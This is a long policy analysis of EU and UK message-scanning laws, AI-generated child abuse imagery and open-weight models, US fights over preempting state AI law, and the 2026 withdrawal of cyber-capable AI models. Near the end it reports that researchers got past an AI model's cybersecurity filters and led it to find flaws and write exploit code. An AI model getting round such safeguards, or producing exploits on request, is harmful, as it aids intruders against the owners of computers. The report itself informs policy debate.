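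Another question is whose messages companies may search. The Irish government, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, suggested "search plans", in which a company would describe its technology and its safeguards against errors. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that even Germany's negotiators did not quite know what this meant. The plans would cover specific parts of a service or, "where possible", individual users. The words "where possible" could make the limit almost meaningless, since a company could say that it was impossible to pick out individuals. The governments also insist that targeting must not reduce the amount of material found, which is hard to reconcile with searching fewer people.

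The Parliament also wants a judge to approve searches in advance, and it has some reason to hold out. "Any text that permits mass surveillance is unlawful," said Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, in Rudl (2026), *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The Council's lawyers seem to agree with her. According to Alexandersson, the governments have not authorised the Irish chair to accept orders aimed only at suspects. The German cable describes a plan to bypass the negotiators and approach the leaders of the Parliament's political groups, though the Irish government denied having contacted those leaders.

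Encryption came back into dispute at the last moment. In the spring the institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But a draft from late November, leaked on 1 December, would remove the explicit protection for them from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to the German Bar Association, which warned that this could allow client-side scanning (Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). No company would have to scan this way, and after Apple's experience few would be eager to. Deleting the protection would still remove a legal barrier and make it easier for governments to press companies to scan.

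The ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss the Irish chair's mandate. Reuter did not give the outcome in his report that evening, but wrote that an agreement at the last scheduled round, on 8 December, was far from certain. Under one option being discussed, companies could choose to scan everyone and could also face wider detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft objected that "mass surveillance AND additional measures" was not a compromise between mass surveillance and targeted measures.

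### Britain's two powers

Britain has adopted a stronger scanning power than the EU has. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a service to use approved technology to find CSAM, including in private messages. Signal and WhatsApp said they would rather leave the country than weaken their encryption. A minister then told the House of Lords that Ofcom would not require scanning until it was technically feasible. That postponed the dispute, but the power stayed in the Act. Before using it, Ofcom had to establish how accurate the technology must be, and it was still consulting on that in December 2024.

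The Home Office used the other power in January 2025, when it secretly ordered Apple, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, to keep a way into the optional end-to-end encrypted backups it offered customers. The law forbids companies to reveal such orders, but the press found out within weeks. The Home Office would not confirm the order and spoke in general terms of protecting people from child abuse and terrorism. Apple responded in February by withdrawing the option from British customers. In August the American intelligence chief announced that Britain had backed down. In October the *Financial Times* reported a second order, limited to British users.

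Apple could already give the police the backups of everyone who had not turned the option on. The order would have added only the backups of people who had, and only once the police had a suspect. But every British customer lost the chance to protect stored photographs and messages from thieves who break into Apple's servers. The Home Office may have had a particular investigation in mind that would justify this, though it never had to describe one because the order was secret. By contrast, anyone in Europe can read the competing drafts of the scanning law and check the claims made for them.

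## Does AI-generated abuse imagery justify restricting open models?

The disputes over scanning mostly concerned pictures of real crimes. Since 2023, offenders have also used AI models to make abuse images, and child-protection groups have asked governments to control the models as well.

AI-generated abuse imagery harms real people. IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Some show real children. A woman whom the IWF calls Olivia suffered sexual abuse between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained models on the old pictures of her to make new ones. Girls have told the IWF they were terrified that parents or classmates would see fake nude pictures that extortionists had made of them. NCMEC says that more than 275 direct victims of AI-made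 abuse images came to light in 2024 and 2025, and that the offender was often someone with direct access to the child.

The IWF says there is no evidence for the argument, made by some people, that a wholly invented picture harms nobody and might even divert an offender from abuse. It cites a Finnish survey of 5,171 people in which 44 per cent said viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37 per cent said they had sought it. The survey asked about CSAM in general, and it cannot show whether viewing the images prompted the interest in contact or came after it. The case for acting does not depend on the answer, because many AI images use real children's faces and the police lose time searching for children who do not exist.

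### One dataset, two headlines

In January 2026 the IWF announced that AI-made abuse videos had increased more than 260-fold, and in March that AI-made images and videos together had increased by 14 per cent. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives both figures, which come from the same records. The 2024 image totals below are calculated by subtraction from the two-year total of 15,036 in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

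| Realistic AI abuse imagery | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages containing it | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | up 14.6% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | down 34% |

Videos went from almost nothing to 43 per cent of the total while still images fell by a third, so the combined total hides both changes. The 260-fold increase in videos is accurate but starts from only 13. If analysts had found another 13 in 2024, the increase would have been about 130-fold. The 14 per cent figure is flawed in a different way, because it counts a video as one item, the same as a single picture. Analysts also put 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43 per cent of the other criminal videos they saw that year.

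These numbers don't measure how much material exists. The IWF can legally search for abuse images as well as act on tips, and it says its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts label an item as AI-made only if its source or file data shows this, so they may count a convincing fake as a photograph. They cannot see what offenders keep on their own computers or share over encrypted networks. The true total is therefore probably higher, though nobody can say by how much or how fast it is growing.

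AI material is also still a small part of what the IWF finds. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the IWF confirmed 311,610 reports in 2025 as containing or linking to CSAM. Fewer than one in 600 of them contained realistic AI imagery.

### What the American reports counted

The American figures rose much faster. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the centre received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. When the figures for the first half of 2025 came out, The New York Times ran the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". The press release for a Senate bill then cited the article.

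Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports, and it says that none of its reports concerned an AI-generated image. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, Amazon compared the data it was gathering to train its models with a database of known CSAM, removed the matches before training and reported them. It deliberately used loose matching, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives".

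Apple had planned to wait for about 30 matches before looking at anyone's photos, because a mistake could have ruined an innocent customer. Amazon was only deciding which files to leave out of a training set, where a mistake does little harm, so a loose filter made sense. But it then sent the same loose matches to NCMEC without saying where the files came from, and NCMEC could do nothing with the reports. Amazon says it warned NCMEC about this in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

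Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, also blamed the reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it whether they were reporting an AI-made image, a typed request for one, or an old photograph that turned up in training data. Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-made CSAM and that there were very few reports of it.

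That was right about Amazon but perhaps too reassuring about the rest. In March 2026 NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) broke down the reports from everyone else:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
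| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | over 3,000 |

Even without Amazon's, these reports total about 330,000, roughly five times the total for 2024. But only about 7,000 of the 21.3 million reports of every kind that year clearly concerned somebody who had made or kept AI-generated CSAM.

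A count of reports measures how often companies noticed something and chose to tick a box, not the number of images, children or offenders. It can be too low as well as too high. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files from 2023 to 2025 as AI-made, while the companies that sent them had labelled only about 11,000.

The count is especially uninformative about open-weight models. A company can report only what happens on its own service, which does not include someone running a downloaded model at home. The 30,000 attempts to generate CSAM probably came mainly from hosted models, because their providers could see the attempts.

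### Why the argument falls on open-weight models

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, explains how developers of open-weight models lose the control that providers of hosted models keep. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, remove its safeguards in the process and pass on the result. The developer cannot see how people use the copies or take them back. A website can delete a model, but people who have already downloaded it can still share it.

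Offenders seem to understand this. The IWF calls open models their "tool of choice", and its analysts have seen dark-web forums ban members who try to use hosted models, for fear that the provider will help the police identify someone. Olivia's case is also consistent with this, because training a model privately on illegal pictures requires a copy of the model.

But the forums show what careful offenders do, and others are less careful. In January 2026 IWF analysts saw 16 images that a forum member claimed to have made with Grok Imagine, a hosted generator from Elon Musk's xAI. Three were illegal under British law, though the IWF could not confirm where they came from. Hugh Nelson, convicted in Britain in 2024, had used a graphics program with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images.

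The IWF does not publish figures on which tools made the images it records, so any estimate of the share due to open-weight models is a guess. The share is probably high for material on the dark web. Schoolchildren who make fake nudes of classmates are more likely to use an app or website, though the people who run such services may rely on an adapted open model.

### Four responses

Governments have mostly acted against the images and the tools made to produce them. The entries below on American law and on images in the EU describe the position in March 2026, when the IWF reviewed it.

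| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made abuse images | Illegal to make, possess or distribute | No uniform ban, and national laws differ | Federal crime to produce if they show a real child or are obscene; 45 states have their own laws |
| Generators made for abuse images | New offence, up to five years in prison; not yet in force in late July 2026 | Banned from the market since 2 December 2026; a draft directive would make them a crime | No federal offence aimed at them |
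| "Nudify" tools | Crime to make or supply, up to three years in prison, since 29 June 2026 | Banned from the market since 2 December 2026 | No federal ban on the tools, but a crime to publish the images |

American law is the most limited, partly for constitutional reasons. A federal district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-made abuse images, but not their production.

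The narrowest response is to criminalise generators made to produce abuse imagery. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer one. The government promises that this "will not criminalise AI developers" whose general models other people misuse. The offence covers the models trained on Olivia's pictures, even on a private computer, though the police would have to find the computer to enforce it. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts counted 202 specialised models, some of them trained on known victims, so the offence could apply to much of the worst material. It may apply to less in future, because the IWF reports that some newer general models give similar results without adaptation. Anyone who used one this way would still be guilty of making the images. The offence stops almost no lawful use, and the police,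 the intelligence agencies and Ofcom have defences for their work.

Nudify services turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. Under section 99 of the same *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the consent of the person shown. The European Commission announced the EU's ban on 2 December in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

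These bans address sexual abuse of children by other children. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudify apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or spread the pictures. Of the reports British children make to have sexual images of themselves removed, 21 per cent involve content altered with AI or by other means. A boy of 14 who cannot find an app may well give up, so a ban could prevent a large share of this abuse. It will do little about services run from countries that allow them, or about offenders who have their own software. The IWF sees no good use for nudify tools. An adult might lawfully alter a picture of himself, but the EU ban allows this. It applies to images made without the explicit consent of the person shown, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

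Developers can also remove abuse images from the data before they train a model. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they search their training data for CSAM, and the IWF's list of hashes could help. Removing these images spares victims a further use of their pictures and has almost no effect on lawful users, because the few innocent files removed by mistake are a tiny share of billions. But it probably has only a modest effect on what a model can produce. A model can combine what it has learned from innocent pictures of children with what it has learned from adult pornography, and an offender can later train a downloaded copy on abuse images. Leaving out all pornography or all pictures of children would work better, but a model trained without pictures of children would be much less useful to illustrators, teachers and doctors.

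Limiting the release of general models would affect many people who have no connection with abuse. In March 2026 the IWF asked for a British AI law requiring developers to test systems before release to ensure that they "cannot be adapted to generate CSAM". A hosted service might come close to meeting that standard, but an open-weight image generator could hardly do so, because anyone can adapt it. Applied literally, the requirement would end the release of such models. That could prevent much of the harm that future models would add, but it would not prevent harm from copies people already have.

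The EU has moved some way in this direction. According to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, an analysis by the law firm Paul Weiss, its ban also covers systems made for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. A hosted service can do both, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot detect abuse on other people's computers. If regulators treat any safeguard that users can remove as inadequate, the ban will limit the release of open image models. Most open models could remain available if regulators require only what a careful developer can do before release, such as cleaning the training data.

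### The case against a general limit

NTIA said that open-weight models let people with little money take part in AI research, reduce the power of a few large companies, and allow hospitals and banks to use a model without sending their data to anyone. It argued that governments should judge these models by marginal risk, the risk they add compared with closed models, smaller models and other existing technology.

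For still images, the comparison favours releasing new models. IWF analysts surveyed one dark-web forum in 2024 and found that 90 per cent of the AI images they assessed were realistic enough to fall under the same law as photographs. An offender who already has a model from that year gains fairly little from a new one that also makes still images, and blocking the new one would deny it to everyone else.

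Analysts found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, and the IWF thinks the release of several open video models that year may have contributed. It also says some offenders seem to have moved from still images to videos, which would explain why still images fell. Even if many of the new videos replaced still images, they were more severe and more lifelike than what offenders could make before. This is the best evidence that releasing an open model can add to the harm.

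The category of open models is also too broad for this argument. An open-weight model that writes only text or software cannot produce a picture. The IWF worries about chatbots that play a child in sexual conversations, but the figures it uses to show the growth of the problem count images and videos. Those figures are a reason to be careful about releasing video generators. Restricting models that write code would need separate evidence, such as evidence that they are used to break into computers. A rule that applied only to the largest models could miss harmful image generators, which can be much smaller than a leading chatbot and still do great harm.

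The child-protection groups answer that the existence of older models doesn't justify releasing better ones. The IWF argues that today's imagery exists because developers released models without consistent safeguards, and that governments should not wait for the harm to grow before acting. It also warns that open models are only months behind hosted ones. NTIA's reasoning gives this reply some support. In 2024 it found too little evidence either to justify limits or to rule them out permanently, but it admitted that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after a model with the dangerous ability had been released. Since nobody can recall the copies, a government that waits for proof may act too late.

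The IWF also cites a March 2026 survey of 2,204 British adults, in which 82 per cent wanted regulation to make AI systems safe by design and 78 per cent wanted companies to test for harm before release. The figures are weak evidence of public views on open models, because it is hard to oppose safety when a question mentions no drawbacks.

The reply is a convincing argument for testing image and video generators before release, but a much weaker one for banning every model that somebody could adapt. In a useful test, experts would try to remove a model's safeguards and then check whether it makes abuse imagery noticeably easier to produce, or more realistic, than the models offenders already have. If it does, the developer could offer it only as a hosted service. If it adds little, withholding the weights would protect few children. The British government can now authorise organisations such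 as the IWF to carry out tests that the law on abuse images would otherwise hinder, but it does not require companies to have their models tested.

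## How have politicians and companies used child safety in fights over AI law?

US politicians have argued more about who may regulate AI than about any particular rule. Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have written their own laws on AI-generated abuse imagery, chatbots that talk to children and the safety of the most powerful models. The Trump administration and many AI companies want a single national standard. Since 2025 they have tried several times to have federal law override the state laws, an approach known as preemption.

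Child safety comes up in fights over AI law in three ways. Some people cite it as the reason for a rule that would protect children. Others offer a child-safety law in return for votes on an unrelated rule. Critics also accuse companies of backing child-safety laws to protect themselves.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban said fifty sets of rules would slow American companies competing with China. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition for states to receive certain federal funds.

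Seventeen Republican governors objected, as did 40 state attorneys general and many child-safety groups. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, tried to find a compromise with Cruz. Their version would have lasted five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety, abuse images and the use of a person's voice or likeness, which matters to Nashville's musicians. The exemption applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics replied that almost any useful rule for chatbots burdens the companies that make them, so the exemption might have protected very little. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

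On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out of the bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. The contest was over a few Republican votes, and those senators gave child safety as one of several reasons, along with the rights of states and performers.

It was a fair argument, since the ban would have reached laws written to protect children. But Blackburn also said states should keep their powers until Congress passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. That implied the override would be acceptable once Congress had passed such laws.

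### The exception in the executive order

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were offering new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed. On 11 December 2025, President Trump instead signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States with laws on the list risked losing some federal broadband money. California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

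The order's exception for child safety applies only to the federal law that Trump told his advisers to draft, which would override state AI laws. The draft must not propose overriding lawful state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or states' own use of AI. The order's parts on lawsuits and funding have no such exception, so the administration could still challenge a state law on children's chatbots in court.

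The exception did not keep the White House out of state debates about children. In February 2026 the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that the administration was working against a Florida attempt to limit AI for minors because it preferred a federal solution. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, publicly attacked the White House over the possibility that it would block state AI laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*.

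The order could not cancel any state law by itself. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) complained that newspapers had reported it as though it could. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later the states were regulating AI more than before. The administration therefore still needed Congress, and needed something to offer it.

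### The bargain of June 2026

In June 2026 the news site Axios reported that the White House was negotiating a package with senators (Stan 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and in return pass a federal age-verification requirement, KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorised digital copies of their voice or appearance. Blackburn was leading work on the text.

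KOSA was a bargaining chip. It does not need an override of state AI laws to work, and the Senate had passed an earlier version without one in 2024, by 91 votes to 3. The House had never voted on that version. Tying the two together meant a senator who wanted KOSA would have to accept the override, and one who opposed the override could expect opponents to call that a vote against children at the next election. Free-speech groups also objected to the child-safety half of the package, because adults would have to prove their age too.

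*Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Thayer, 2026), an opinion piece in the Daily Signal, defends the general idea of such a trade. It describes preemption as a bargain in which Congress may ask the states to step back only if it provides protections of its own, and "broader preemption demands broader federal protections". That is a sensible test when the federal law covers the same issues as the state laws it replaces. For example, a national rule on children's chatbots could reasonably replace 27 state rules on the same subject. The June package was a worse match because KOSA mainly concerns platforms such as social networks. Passing it would do nothing for someone who loses the protection of a state law on, say, AI in hiring or the safety of advanced models.

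The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a different proposal, a 269-page draft that would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use or deploy them. Large developers would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the issues covered by California, New York and Illinois safety laws for advanced models would become federal matters.

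Opponents of this draft also brought up children. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group concerned mainly with dangerous AI, told Roll Call that states had "already enacted laws that do far more" on child safety and consumer protection. That was true but only partly relevant, because on its face the draft would have left in place state laws that regulate use, such as one on how a chatbot may talk to a 13-year-old. The laws it was most likely to override were those on catastrophic risk, Steinhauser's main subject. His group had a good argument that a weak federal rule would replace these stronger state laws, and that argument did not depend on child safety.

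### OpenAI and the California measure

In California, a company was accused of using children as a shield. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill restricting which companion chatbots companies may offer to minors, saying it could lead to a total ban on minors using them. Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for parents and campaigns on children's use of technology, had co-sponsored the bill. Lobbyists for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

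California lets campaigners put a proposal directly to voters if they gather enough signatures. Common Sense Media was soon pushing its own ballot measure, as Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* noted that autumn, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced that they would drop both measures and support a single proposal, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

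Common Sense Media (2026) listed the proposal's main provisions. Companies would have to estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to those under 18. They could not show advertisements aimed at children, or let a chatbot foster emotional dependence in a child or simulate a romance with one. Parents would get controls, and alerts if a child showed signs of self-harm. Independent auditors would look for risks to children and report to the state attorney general, who could investigate and seek penalties.

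Both sides explained why they had joined forces. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with parents and lawmakers, and that trust mattered for "the societal license to be able to operate". OpenAI was then facing several lawsuits, four of them over suicides that the plaintiffs blamed on ChatGPT. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said that competing measures would have confused voters and that his organisation had written the joint text.

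The Wall Street Journal reported in January that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the measure. A campaign committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, then asked child-safety groups for their support. The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI funded the coalition entirely, but that the coalition's emails and website did not mention the company. Some partners said they had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quoted one non-profit leader describing "a very grimy feeling". OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment before publication.

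The funding was on the public record. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form that a company lawyer signed on 22 January for the state's campaign-finance records, gives the committee's full name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But a small charity answering an email about protecting children has little reason to search campaign filings, and the invitation left out the sponsor's name, which the charity would obviously have wanted to know.

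In March a coalition of child-safety and civil-society groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative. EPIC (2026), the privacy group that had fought the FBI's encryption plans in the 1990s, argued that the measure "was designed to protect OpenAI, not children". It said that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue, and that it let a company responsible for harm write the rules. The letter cited at least seven families who had sued over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and OpenAI's own disclosure that more than a million users a week talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts.

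The complaint about lawsuits is the most serious, because a family's claim for damages can cost a company more than a regulator's fine and can force it to disclose internal documents. Common Sense Media's summary is consistent with this complaint, since it mentions enforcement only by the attorney general. But that omission is weak evidence, and it would not by itself take away families' rights under other laws. The complaint that a company wrote the rules is less convincing, because Common Sense Media says it drafted them and had campaigned for similar rules that OpenAI opposed.

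State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the chatbot law that Newsom did sign in 2025, raised the separate problem that the measure would have put its rules into the state constitution, making them hard to revise. Technology changes quickly, and a company that expects stricter rules might like a text that legislators cannot easily tighten.

#### Why the motive does not settle the matter

OpenAI lobbied against a children's chatbot bill in 2025 and paid for a measure on the same subject in 2026. A company's motives don't determine whether a rule is good. Limits on chatbots that simulate romance with children were as good or bad an idea in 2025, when OpenAI opposed them, as they were a few months later, because the children's situation had not changed. Gizmodo suggested that OpenAI's support had another motive, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, also has a company that verifies people's identity.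 Even if that were the reason, whether age checks protect children does not depend on who profits from them.

Knowing a company's motive still helps readers decide which clauses to read most carefully. A company that wants protection from lawsuits, for example, will care about the clauses on liability, enforcement and amendment. If the rest of the measure is worth having, legislators can keep it and remove those clauses.

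Age checks also have drawbacks that neither side discussed at length in its statements. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million adult users and 1 million users under 18, and software correctly classifies 95 per cent of each group. It would treat 500,000 adults as children and 50,000 children as adults. A misclassified adult might have to upload an identity document to get the normal service back. Many people would find that a nuisance, but it may deter someone who wants to ask a chatbot about leaving a violent partner.

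OpenAI seems to have conceded more in the merged text than it offered alone. In April 2026 it published a child-safety blueprint. *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), from Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, called the blueprint a set of "half-measures" that ignored emotional attachment, romantic role-play, suicide and violence. The January measure had addressed all four. Fairplay also wanted OpenAI to stop obstructing state bills such as the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model text published by EPIC, so the critics were promoting their own alternative.

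The measure needed about 875,000 valid signatures to reach the November 2026 ballot as a constitutional amendment. Common Sense Media had said from the start that it would accept a law from the legislature instead, and Gizmodo later described the act as proposed legislation. No filing or statement from either side shows that it reached the ballot or became law.

### Do children crowd out catastrophic risk?

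Some people who worry about AI helping to make biological weapons, or escaping human control, fear that lawmakers will pass a children's law and consider AI dealt with. The one clear case of competition for time came when Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation, scheduled before the August 2026 recess, saying that he wanted to focus on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This delayed the work by weeks at most, since by September Cruz was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and would also override state AI laws.

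The best-known experiments on crowding out tested the effect in the other direction, examining the complaint that talk of AI destroying humanity draws attention away from harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and analysis plans registered in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various risks. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms.

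This suggests that people can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. Stories about children might still reduce concern about catastrophe, which started lower and might be easier to displace. Researchers could test this directly by showing some people stories about children harmed by chatbots and then asking everyone in the study about the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic. The answers would only measure what people feel just after reading a headline, and no survey can show how a Senate committee's chair will use its limited time to consider bills.

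The history of the proposed federal ban on state AI laws suggests that arguments about child safety have mostly helped efforts to regulate catastrophic risk. The ban, which the Senate removed in July 2025, would have applied to state laws on catastrophic risk as well as those on children. Three months after the vote, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Few senators had been thinking about that law, but the parents and child-safety groups who fought the ban also protected it.

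That alliance is easy to break. If supporters of an override exempt child-safety laws, parents' groups and many Republicans lose their strongest reason to oppose it, while laws on advanced models could still be overridden. In his order, Trump instructed his advisers to include this exemption in their draft law, and Obernolte and Trahan's distinction between developing a model and using it would have much the same effect. People who care about catastrophic risk therefore have more to fear from a well-drafted exemption for child-safety laws than from public attention to children's safety.

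### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on children's use of chatbots, along with jobs and electricity bills. The law firm did not list catastrophic risk among the concerns.

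The state laws remain in force for now. Rijo's *Democrats win Congress* (2026) concluded that the Democrats' victory ended Republicans' chance of a federal override for at least two years, and that state-by-state regulation would probably expand. The executive order also remains in force, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since December 2025.

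The bargain over children could return in another form, with the president refusing to sign a popular children's bill unless Congress adds an override. Vetoing such a bill would be awkward, though, after an election in which both parties promised to protect children. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If every member voted, overturning a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a strong law on advanced models with a narrower override in the first months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it.

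Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on 17 November that some senators hoped to attach online-safety measures to the annual defence bill before the old Congress ends. Republicans had tried to attach the override to the same annual bill a year earlier.

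## Who should have access to AI that can find and exploit software flaws?

While Congress argued over who should regulate AI, the Trump administration used a 2018 export law to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic, off the market. Officials feared that foreign spies would use the models to break into computers. Security professionals replied that the order also took them away from the people who protect those computers.

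### Why attack and defence start alike

A software flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do something its developers never intended, such as crash or expose private files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Defenders and intruders both search programs for flaws, then often write a small exploit to confirm that a flaw is real and see how serious it is. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender writes a repair, called a patch, and the intruder runs the exploit on somebody else's computer. CEPA, a think tank, quotes the security expert Anne Neuberger as saying that the first steps in attacking and defending a network "look exactly the same".

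An AI provider can rarely tell from a request to find flaws in a program whether the user is a defender or an intruder. That depends on who owns the computers that run the program and whether the owner has agreed to a test. The provider can refuse everybody, help everybody or find out who its users are.

Anthropic first tried the third course. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video program FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase,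 and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. On 2 June it announced about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. The approved partners got Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity filters lifted, and the public got Fable 5, the same model with the filters on. The filters are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and pass risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the filters were strong enough for general release. A week earlier, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards that strong.

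Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way past the filters. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was already worried about what such models could do to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

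A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic argued instead, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence to give either model to any foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

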